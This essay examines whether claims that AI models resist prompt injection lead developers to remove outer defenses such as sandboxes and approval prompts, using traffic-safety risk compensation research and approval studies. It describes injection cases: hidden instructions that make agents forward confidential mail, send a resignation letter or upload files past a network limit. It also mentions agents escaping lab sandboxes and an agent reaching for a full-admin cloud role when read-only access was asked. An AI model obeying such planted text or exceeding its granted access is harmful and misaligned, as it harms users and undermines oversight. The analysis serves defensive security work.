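# Do Claims of Built-in AI Robustness Lead Developers to Drop Other Defenses?

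## What built-in robustness, outer defenses and risk compensation are

Products built on AI models have two kinds of defense against attackers. The model's maker trains it to refuse malicious instructions, and the company building the product adds protections around the model, such as a closed-off environment that limits the files it can touch or a person who has to approve each command before it runs. Researchers studying cars have argued since the 1970s over whether people give up other protections when one improves, and whether they are still safer than before if they do. The same questions now arise for AI because some models have become much harder to fool since 2025.

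### One hidden instruction, layer by layer

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as opening web pages, sending email and running commands on a computer. It works in a loop, reading the result of its last action and choosing the next one until it finishes the task. It is vulnerable because the user's request and a stranger's web page both reach it as text, and it has no reliable way to tell which text has the authority to instruct it.

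Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an example in November 2025. A user asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests, and one email contains white text, invisible to the user, that directs the agent to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's own automated attacker discovered. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf.

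Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to compare three suppliers, and one supplier's page has a line of white text telling AI assistants to upload the manager's contracts folder to a web address.

A content scanner, which Anthropic calls a probe, may catch the line before the model acts on it. Crude injections are easier to catch. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the best current attacks read like ordinary office correspondence, and recognizing one is about as hard as recognizing a lie, often because the scanner lacks the context needed to judge it.

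If the scanner misses the line, the model reads it and either follows it or continues comparing suppliers. The model's built-in robustness is its resistance to attack, measured with no other protection running. Developers build this resistance through training. For example, Anthropic plants injections in simulated web content during training and rewards the model for refusing to comply.

If the trick works, the model will issue a command to upload the folder. An automatic action check can then examine the command and block it. In auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's products, such a check approves the agent's actions in place of the user. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and if so, either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent. An older defense is the permission prompt, which asks the manager whether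 to allow the upload. The manager may well say yes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of such prompts.

Other defenses do not depend on anyone spotting the attack. A sandbox walls the agent off from the rest of the computer. If the contracts folder is outside the sandbox, even an agent that has been fooled cannot open it. A network limit lets the agent connect only to approved addresses, so an upload to an unknown site fails. Data can still leak despite these defenses. An outside party showed Anthropic that a planted file could make its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network limit did not stop this because it had to allow Anthropic's own address.

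Outer defenses are protections that a builder can switch off without changing the model, such as scanners, action checks, permission prompts, sandboxes and network limits. ("Builder" here means anyone who develops a product with an AI model or runs an agent, including staff at AI labs.) The boundary is a little arbitrary. *How we contain Claude across products* groups scanners with the model, because both affect only what an agent tends to do, while a sandbox limits what it can do. Lecture slides from UT Austin sort the layers by the failure each one contains. Limits on file and network access keep a successful injection from turning into a harmful action, and checkpoints and logs deal with the damage if it does. Defense in depth means using several independent protections so that one failure does not cause harm.

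### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. The same test can produce both a reassuring number and a worrying one, depending on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a system card, a document reporting safety and capability tests. In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against the model with no safeguards. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

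At a 0.56% success rate, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts got through. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 27 of the scenarios. Instead, the successes were clustered, because some tasks had a weak spot that the attacker could exploit repeatedly while others withstood all 200 attempts. The average doesn't show developers which kind of task their own product resembles.

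Another common figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within *k* attempts. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, this would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the attacker's chance of success was 17.8% on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula would put that chance above 99% by the 30th attempt, so clustering matters here too, and testers have to measure the figure directly. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. A rate therefore applies to a particular model in a particular setting. It also depends heavily on the attacker, since a model may do well on a fixed list of known attacks and still fail against a new one. Anthropic warns that such lists "can provide a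 false sense of security".

A builder needs to know both the bare model's rate and the pass-through rate, which is the share of successful attacks on the model that also get past an outer defense. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attacks that do harm.

### Risk compensation and the offset share

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. A standard example is a driver with anti-lock brakes who follows the car in front more closely. The offset share is the fraction of an expected risk reduction that this change in behavior cancels.

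Suppose a company's agent receives 1,000 injected instructions a year. Its old model follows 5% of them, and the company's outer defenses fail to stop a fifth of those, so 10 attacks do harm. A new model follows only 1%. If the company changes nothing else, the expected number of harmful attacks drops by 8, to 2 a year.

| What the company does | Attacks that beat the model | Pass-through rate | Attacks that do harm | Offset share |
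|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, all defenses | 50 | 20% | 10 | – |
| New model, all defenses | 10 | 20% | 2 | 0% |
| New model, no approvals for routine tasks | 10 | 60% | 6 | 50% |
| New model, no outer defenses | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| New model, no outer defenses, twice as many hostile pages | 20 | 100% | 20 | 225% |

An offset share of 100% means no net gain, and a higher share means net harm. The bottom row also shows that people can compensate by exposing themselves to more danger, without removing any further protection. Gerald Wilde of Queen's University in Canada proposed a stronger and much more disputed theory, risk homeostasis, in 1982. Under this theory, people return to a fixed target level of risk, so the offset is always complete.

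Risk compensation can be reasonable. Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight," and it offers a container for Claude Code so that the agent can run inside it without a person approving each action. The developer knowingly gives up one protection, relying on another, and gets more work done.

A defense can also be missing for reasons other than risk compensation. A useful test is whether the builder would put the defense back after learning that the model was weaker than advertised. A builder who was compensating would put it back, but the news would make little difference for at least three other kinds of behavior.

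Inattention is the behavior most easily confused with risk compensation. People who supervise a system that rarely misbehaves stop watching it closely, without deciding that it is safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for inattention caused by repeatedly clicking to approve actions, and says that users escape it either by running the agent in a sandbox or by switching off all permission prompts. A user who switches the prompts off out of irritation may have no opinion about prompt injection. Usage data can be hard to interpret. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more, so they have probably shifted some of their attention rather than lost it.

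Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else would bear the loss. A start-up that knows the danger might still let its agent read customers' mail without restricting the agent's network access, because a leak would mostly hurt the customers. The start-up would change its behavior in response to liability rules but not to news about the model's robustness.

Defenses can also be missing through ordinary neglect, because nobody got around to installing them or somebody configured them badly. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic said it was now setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The blogger Martin Alderson infers that the clusters had lacked good outbound controls before, and he worries that overconfidence about models contributed to agents escaping from sandboxes at the leading labs. He may be right, but a missing control looks the same whether it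 was left out through confidence or haste, so only evidence about the reasons can show which it was.

### What a robustness claim looks like

When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that its resistance to prompt injection excited him more than any of the evaluation scores. He called the model "our least prompt injectable model yet" and "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in lines that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted on his blog. Cherny also credited the outer defenses. With the model's own alignment, the probes and auto mode layered together, he wrote, "the success rate for prompt injection attacks drops to ~0" (quoted in *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, a blog post by the software vendor ClawSouls).

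So he made a strong claim about the model and a stronger one about the model with two outer defenses. These claims are easy to confuse. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, names only the model, though the article explains that the attack success rate in browser tests was zero only with auto mode on, and was 3.7% for the model alone.

In a post that Alderson quotes, Cherny also wrote that "we have largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice". "In practice" seems to refer to products with their defenses running, but the chart he attached shows results for Claude models without additional safeguards. In those results, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker beats Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Alderson objects that a weakness attackers can exploit about once in 500 tries is nowhere near solved, and that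 no engineer would accept a database vulnerability fix that worked only 99.99% of the time.

Seven months earlier, OpenAI had been more cautious. It wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although it was optimistic about continuing to reduce the real-world risk. Anthropic itself had called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" that November, and said that a 1% attack success rate still represented meaningful risk. Outside the labs, this caution persisted into the summer. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security foundation, called it an "unresolved problem" in June. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier responded to the Opus 5 results by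 calling prevention impossible in the general case, but granted that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

These statements can both be true, because OpenAI was denying that anyone will ever have a guarantee, while Cherny was claiming that attacks have a very low success rate. Problems would arise if a builder mistook a claim about a product with layered defenses for a claim about the model and dropped those defenses.

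### The four links

For that worry to be right, four things have to hold:

1. Someone claims that a model resists attack by itself.
2. Builders believe the claim.
3. They remove an outer defense because they believe it.
4. Total risk rises as a result.

Cherny's posts come close to making the claim, though he also credited the layers. Belief is harder to observe, but people sometimes describe it. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email an agent running on Opus 4.6 and extract a secret file. After more than 6,000 failed attempts, he wrote, "I am less worried about prompt injection now." His confidence came largely from his own experiment, in which the agent also had instructions not to reply to emails.

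Developers who believe a model is robust may act on that belief in different ways. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, called resistance to injection "the key to unlocking the confidence to do a host of activities", which would increase exposure even if every defense stayed in place. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's next set of strong results, in August. He resolved to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

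A developer who does remove a defense may still end up safer than before. The imaginary company that stopped requiring approval for routine tasks went from 10 harmful attacks a year to 6. Whether a real company would have more or fewer harmful attacks than before depends on how much the model has improved and how many attacks the removed defense used to stop.

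## The view that builders will use up the safety gain

The pessimistic view of robustness claims applies even to careful builders. It holds that people take more risks when a protection reduces the harm they expect from them. Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns how quickly the car now stops and leaves the same relative margin as before. Vrolix (2006) quotes them at the start of a review of the research that followed, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*.

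### Speed as something drivers buy

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned the idea into a model in 1975. In the mid-1960s, US regulators had begun to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would be 20% higher without these devices, but the studies assumed people in safer cars would drive as they had before.

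Peltzman's driver trades safety for speed, which saves time and can be fun. Peltzman called the whole bundle "driving intensity", and in a passage that LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* reproduces, he wrote that drivers can get more of it "only by forgoing some safety". The expected harm from going faster is the added chance of a crash multiplied by the harm a crash would do. A seat belt reduces the harm a crash would do, so each extra mile per hour now adds less expected harm, while its benefit stays the same. A driver who was content at 60 miles per hour therefore speeds up until the expected harm from each extra mile per hour again equals its benefit, perhaps at 65. The higher speed causes more crashes, which cancel some of the protection.

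The belt protects only the person wearing it, so the extra crashes move some of the harm from people inside the car to pedestrians and cyclists, even if the driver ends up safer. Peltzman reported this pattern in US data over time, with fewer deaths among car occupants, more among pedestrians and more nonfatal accidents. He concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete". Critics have disputed the statistics ever since. Peltzman himself called the paper "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said he would ask an undergraduate to redo it.

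Other economists soon broadened "intensity" to cover more than speed. Vrolix lists some of Orr's 1982 additions, such as letting small children stand in the front seat, lending the car to teenagers, and driving in bad weather or when tired or drunk. This broader definition is easier to apply to AI. A builder with a more robust model could drop approvals to reduce interruptions, or could connect the agent to a customer inbox, let it browse unfamiliar sites and leave it running overnight. The customers whose mail it reads would be exposed to the added risk, as pedestrians are when drivers take more risks.

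### A fixed target

Peltzman's driver may well keep part of the safety gain, but under Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, the driver keeps none of it in the long run.

Wilde compares people to a house thermostat in *Safety Incentive Programmes* (2011) and a companion article in the same encyclopaedia of occupational safety. Everyone has a target level of risk, the amount they will accept for the benefits of risky behavior, and continually compares it with the risk they perceive. If the road feels safer than the target, they speed up or pay less attention, and if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. Together, these adjustments produce the accident rate. News and experience of accidents then change how much risk people perceive, but only after a delay. A slow thermostat makes the temperature swing without changing its average, and Wilde argues that a new safety device can similarly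 disturb the accident rate for a while but cannot lower it permanently.

Four kinds of expected cost and benefit set the target. The driver examples in the table are standard in the literature on the theory, and the builder examples are analogies.

| What sets the target | For a driver | For a builder |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the risky choice | Time saved by speeding | Work done without waiting for approvals |
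| Costs of the risky choice | Fines, repairs, higher insurance premiums | Cleaning up a leak, lost customers, lawsuits |
| Benefits of the safe choice | Discounts for accident-free driving | Passing a customer's security review |
| Costs of the safe choice | An uncomfortable seat belt, lost time | Constant prompts, blocked websites, slower releases |

On this theory, accidents stay down only if people's target level of risk changes. Wilde therefore favors paying people to avoid accidents over improving their equipment. He cites a German scheme that offered truck and van drivers 350 marks for each half-year without an at-fault accident. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their previous level in the first year and stayed there for over three decades.

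His favorite warning is about an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly. He argues that smokers would smoke twice as many, so each smoker's risk would be unchanged. Fewer would quit and more people would start, so deaths from smoking would rise, though people would then cut back on other unhealthy habits. Harm from AI agents could rise in a similar way even if no one removed any defenses, because companies that had avoided agents for fear of prompt injection might start using them once they heard that the danger had passed.

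The theory also covers people who become too cautious. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, deaths and injuries dropped sharply at first. According to Vrolix, accident rates returned to their previous level within a year. Wilde attributes this to drivers finding the roads less dangerous than they had feared.

At the imaginary company from the previous section, a better model would cut harmful attacks from 10 a year to 2 if nothing else changed. Any result above 2 would fit risk compensation, but risk homeostasis requires the number to return to 10 and stay there. That could happen if the company removed every outer defense, or if it kept them all but gave the agent so much more to do that the agent encountered five times as many injected instructions.

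That second route matters because Wilde says that accidents stay constant per hour on the road or per head of population. He accepts that accidents per kilometer have fallen enormously, but people have used the improvement to travel farther and faster. An AI lab could likewise truthfully report that attacks succeed far less often per attempt, even if the number of people harmed each year stayed the same.

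John Adams, a geographer at University College London, has his own version of the "risk thermostat". In *Risk and Culture*, Adams (2016) describes a setting that ranges from reckless to timid but is never zero, since even staying in bed carries some risk. Rewards raise the setting. Accidents, including those people only see on television, affect how dangerous an activity seems, and people change their behavior when the perceived danger doesn't match their setting. Adams calls this risk compensation, but he made Wilde's stronger prediction for British drivers after the 1983 seat-belt law, that they would restore the risk "with which they had previously been content" unless the setting itself had dropped.

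Adams adds that people with different outlooks read the same evidence differently, especially when experts disagree. His "individualist" assumes that something is safe until somebody proves it dangerous, and his "egalitarian" assumes the reverse. Experts do disagree about prompt injection, so after reading the same system card, one builder could take more risk and another less.

In *Risky Business*, Adams (1999) describes a truck driver and a cyclist sharing a road. Either can cause a collision, but only the cyclist is likely to die in it. Adams uses the truck driver to stand for everyone who controls large risks, including the people who decide how safe consumer goods will be, because they are usually well insulated from the consequences. If builders adjust their precautions mainly in response to their own losses, they may keep those losses steady while the risk to users rises. Here risk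 compensation overlaps with moral hazard, and Adams treats the two as the same thing.

### When people compensate

People hardly react to some safety measures. In a 2000 lecture, also titled *Risky Business*, the injury-prevention specialist James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on whether people "use up" added safety by taking more risks. He proposed four conditions, which Vrolix sets out. People are unlikely to compensate for a measure if they don't notice it, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change, or if someone tightly controls what they do.

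Hedlund was writing about road users, so applying his conditions to a builder who reads that a model resists attack is an inference, but they fit fairly well.

A driver can feel better brakes through the pedal, but greater robustness is harder to notice. An agent that ignores a hidden instruction carries on with its task, and the builder may never learn that anything happened. Most builders will learn of the improvement only through public claims, such as the ones Boris Cherny made for Opus 5. If a lab made a model more robust and told nobody, few builders would drop other defenses in response, and users would get nearly the whole benefit.

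Hedlund's condition about effect covers attitudes and perceived risk as well as the physical task. A robustness claim affects builders almost entirely through their perception of risk. Some will dismiss the claim, and others will feel safer, as Irarrázaval did after his public experiment.

The motive is probably the easiest condition to meet. Permission prompts interrupt people, who approve nearly all of them anyway. Network limits block sites that an agent needs for legitimate work. A builder who already wanted to remove these defenses can justify it more easily after the announcement.

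Freedom to adjust varies most. A programmer working alone can easily switch off the prompts, while an employee whose security department fixes the settings may have no choice, whatever they believe about the model. Drivers are more like the lone programmer, because most traffic laws, as Vrolix notes, are loosely enforced.

Hedlund's rules identify when compensation is unlikely. Meeting all four conditions only makes it possible. Bjoernskau's *Hypotheses on risk compensation* similarly treats motives as necessary but not sufficient, because drivers also need a way to act on them.

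The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik proposed a longer list of factors in 2004, adapted from work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen, and two of them make the prediction for AI more specific. The first is that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that limit injuries, so anti-lock brakes should change driving more than airbags do. Built-in robustness resembles the brakes, since it makes a successful attack less likely, whereas a sandbox is closer to an airbag. If the analogy holds, builders will relax more when they get a more robust model than when they get a better sandbox. Elvik also expected people to react most where they had already been holding back. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road speed up when engineers widen it, and builders who had kept their agents away from email because of prompt injection may be the quickest to connect them.

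### Drift without a decision

Builders can also lose their defenses slowly, without reacting to any announcement. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. NASA officials had known about a problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that they repeatedly approved flights anyway. Each safe return made the problem look more acceptable, until departing from the rules became routine. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

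In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay quoted at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). He argues that companies let the output of language models trigger consequential actions even though the models do not reliably follow instructions, particularly when an attacker is involved. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, the companies gradually become less careful or skip human oversight entirely, reasoning that "it worked last time". In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

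That confusion can be large. Suppose an agent has read 10,000 web pages with no recorded incidents. If 20 of the pages contained injections and the model resisted them all, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 14% (at the 95% confidence level, treating the attempts as independent). If none of the pages contained an injection, the record provides no evidence about resistance. And if one injection did work and copied a file to a stranger without the builder noticing, the record might look the same.

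A clean record can also mislead if outer defenses were running at the time. For example, the network limit may have stopped three uploads that nobody investigated. A builder who credits the model for a year without incidents may then remove the limit that prevented them.

Drift is hard to explain with the thermostat theories, in which accidents correct people who have grown too confident. Wilde allows for one exception. People who consistently underestimate a danger will live with more risk than they want, just as a thermometer that always reads wrong will keep a house at the wrong temperature. Prompt injection seems likely to be such a danger, since successful attacks can be rare, damaging and hard to see. If so, builders could take more risk than they intended and find out only after a serious breach.

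A public claim of robustness may speed up the drift by giving people a respectable reason for what they were already doing. In any single company, it would be hard to separate the effect of the claim from that of a long uneventful record, though someone relying on the record might respond to news of a weaker model by saying that nothing has gone wrong yet.

### The direction of the response and its size

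The main theoretical objection to the pessimistic view is that it assumes, without argument, that people's response to a safety gain will be large enough to cancel it. Peltzman's model predicts that people will take more risk but, as Vrolix points out, it does not predict how much more. Peltzman has said that his critics accept the basic theory and that the continuing debate is about the size of the response.

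LibreTexts gives an example in which more intensive driving completely offsets a car's added safety features. Let *r* be the chance of an accident and *S* the car's safety features, and let driving intensity equal *S* × *r*. The driver's satisfaction is (1 − *r*) × intensity, or *S* × *r* × (1 − *r*). With *S* = 1, the driver's best choice is *r* = 50%, an absurdly high figure that the textbook chose to make its graphs readable. If *S* doubles, an engineer who expects the driver to behave as before predicts that the risk will fall to 25%. But doubling *S* doubles the driver's satisfaction at every level of risk, so the best choice is still 50%, and the driver drives twice as intensively.

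This happens because two effects cancel. Extra intensity now adds less risk, which encourages the driver to choose more of it. The driver is also better off overall, and so wants more safety as well as more speed. With a different formula for satisfaction, either effect could be larger. LibreTexts warns that "theory alone cannot answer the question" of what happens on real roads.

The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, explained the same gap on Econlib using ordinary shopping. When a price falls, people buy more, but the law of demand does not imply that they spend more in total. For drivers, risk takes the place of money, and intensity takes the place of the goods. Economists measure how strongly purchases respond to price with a number called elasticity, written *e* here. If *e* is constant and a safety improvement divides the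 risk per unit of intensity by *S*, people choose *S*^*e* times as much intensity, and their total risk changes by a factor of *S*^(*e* − 1). The table shows the results when the risk per unit of intensity halves.

| Elasticity | Intensity, compared with before | Risk, compared with before | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 71% | 41% |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 100% | 100% |
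| 2 | 4.0 times | 200% | 300% |

Risk homeostasis amounts to the claim that the elasticity is always 1. It would be strange if that were true of everybody, especially given Wilde's own account, in which people set their target at the level of risk where they expect the greatest overall benefit. Someone who is maximizing benefit has no general reason to hold risk constant when a given speed becomes safer or more dangerous. Their target should change too, rising or falling depending on how much they still want to go faster.

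*Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) summarizes a different objection from Elvik, that no result could count against homeostasis theory without an independent way of measuring the target. If accidents stay level after a safety measure, the theory's defenders can say they predicted it, and if accidents fall, they can say the target must have changed. Wilde can answer that he does make a testable prediction, that incentives will reduce accidents, and cite the German truck drivers, but the success of incentives isn't evidence that better equipment fails to reduce accidents.

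Nobody can derive the elasticity for builders from theory, and it could differ a good deal from the elasticity for drivers. A company with enough work can run four times as many agents by the end of the week, while a driver with excellent brakes can't go four times as fast on a city street. Builders therefore have a wider range of possible responses, both good and bad.

Henderson raised a further objection with Peltzman at the workshop. Driving faster benefits people by saving them time, and a count of deaths and injuries leaves out that benefit. A count of successful attacks would likewise leave out the extra work that a builder's agents get done.

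## The view that robust models justify lighter outer defenses

Outer defenses take time that people could spend on other work, including better protection. People who favor lighter defenses argue that builders have limited effort to spend on security, and that some older defenses no longer deserve their share of it. They rarely argue that a robust model needs no outer defenses.

### The price of a precaution

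The argument is older than AI agents. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, asked why ordinary computer users ignore advice about passwords and suspicious links, and concluded that ignoring it is usually rational. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thought that experts recommended any precaution that reduced risk at all, as if the user's time were free. He proposed a stricter test, that a precaution should cost less than the harm it prevents:

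cost < Δ*p* × *H*

Here Δ*p* is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and *H* is the harm a victim suffers. In phishing, criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Herley put the share of users who fell for it at 0.37% a year and assumed that each victim lost 10 hours recovering, an average of 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take a user 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times as much time as the habit would save even if it worked perfectly.

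The harm an outer defense prevents is the number of attacks that beat the model, times the share of them the defense stops, times the damage each would have done. Better built-in robustness reduces the number of attacks that beat the model, but the defense takes as much time and money to run as before. At the imaginary company described earlier, approvals for routine tasks prevented 20 harmful attacks a year with the old model and would prevent only 4 with the new one. If staff spend 500 hours a year on those approvals, the time spent per prevented attack rises from 25 hours to 125.

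That may still be worth it if the attack would have leaked every customer's files. Herley could set a low upper limit on the harm from phishing because he had an estimate of how often it succeeded and banks refunded most of the stolen money. Builders have no comparable estimate for prompt injection, and nobody has promised to refund their customers. Herley also complained that security experts had little data on real attacks, and he noted that his paper should not encourage people to ignore security policies.

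### Defenses that did little

Herley also wanted experts to retire advice that no longer helped, because following one instruction leaves people less attention for the next. Password rules are a good precedent. Many organizations used to require digits and symbols in passwords and a new password every few months. Herley pointed out that regular changes help only if a thief waits weeks before using a stolen password.

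The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, now forbid both requirements. A service that follows them must force a password change only when there is evidence that the password has been compromised. The guidelines also require a password to have at least 15 characters if it is the only proof of identity. The service must check new passwords against a list of common and stolen ones and limit failed login attempts. Users don't have to think about these last two defenses unless they block something.

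Permission prompts may be another defense that provides little protection. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

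Knowing about the danger did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more freely. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, the results give little reason to think that warning people about the risks would make them read the prompts.

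### Defenses that people switch off

A defense may protect nobody if it irritates users enough that they bypass it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) made this argument for OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, under the heading "Approval friction harms security". Frustrated users of Codex, the company's coding agent, switch to a mode with no enforced limits, write rules that allow broad categories of commands, or approve commands they don't understand. The team found one settings file that always allowed the agent to launch Codex with its protections off.

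*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives some idea of the consequences of lighter defenses. In 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging files, the users had chosen to approve everything automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. We can't know how many of these users would have caught the mistake if the agent had asked for approval.

People who switch off prompts because they find them annoying might do so even with a weak model, so a less annoying defense could reduce total risk regardless of what they believe about robustness.

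### Auto mode becomes the default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in Claude Code. From August 14, new sessions on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the default on every plan with version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

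With this change, Anthropic replaced one outer defense, human approval, with another, an automatic check that blocks actions it judges too risky. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, users' own rules about what the agent must ask for or may never do still apply, and organizations can turn auto mode off. The sandbox is a separate protection.

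Some users gained a defense, because auto mode sets aside any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Commands that nobody had been checking now go through the automatic check. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March, it called the mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions altogether, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action.

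In one internal incident that Anthropic says the check prevented, Claude responded to a request for read-only access to billing data by trying to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. No attacker was involved, so even a model that resists every injected instruction could make this mistake. Approvals and automatic checks therefore keep some of their value even as built-in robustness improves.

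OpenAI had made a similar but optional change in April. Its Auto-review mode hands approvals to a second agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the main agent keeps the same sandbox, network limits and file limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrated the reduction in interruptions with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720. The reviewing agent denied 7 of them, and only 3 of those ended with a question to the user. The team warned against treating the mode as a guarantee of security, because testers had misled it.

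### The trial of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the new default came from an experiment. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran in either case.)

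The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the check disagreed, so it is possible to reconstruct the full results.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
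|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. Keeping human approval as well as the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, while still requiring users to answer every prompt.

A developer who answers 100 prompts a day and takes five seconds on each spends about 35 hours on them in a working year. For a developer as careful as the average tester, with no automatic check, the prompts save as much time as they take only if dangerous commands would otherwise cause at least 255 hours of damage a year. If the check is already running, the damage would have to exceed 6,000 hours. Manual approval is even less useful in practice, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions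 start with permission checks bypassed and so show no prompts.

All of this depends on whether developers behave like the testers, who had nothing to lose if the code was damaged because it wasn't theirs. Someone whose own database is at risk has a better reason to read the prompt. Fatigue can't fully explain the testers' poor results, since even early in a session they missed about five in six dangerous commands. Perhaps they didn't care much about the project, or couldn't tell from the prompt what the command would do. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, users had approved prompts that contained too little information about the effects.

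People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, including all 7 unrequested ones. This group stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions.

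These percentages are not directly comparable with the testers' 13.6%, because an unwanted lounge pass is very different from a destructive command. But they are still some evidence that a builder could improve human approval instead of abandoning it. Cutting the number of prompts may not be enough, since a third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

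### Real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use, where users have something at stake, unlike testers. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a business's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

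These percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own modes. If they preferred manual approval for delicate work on live systems, those sessions would contain more serious accidents even if approval worked well.

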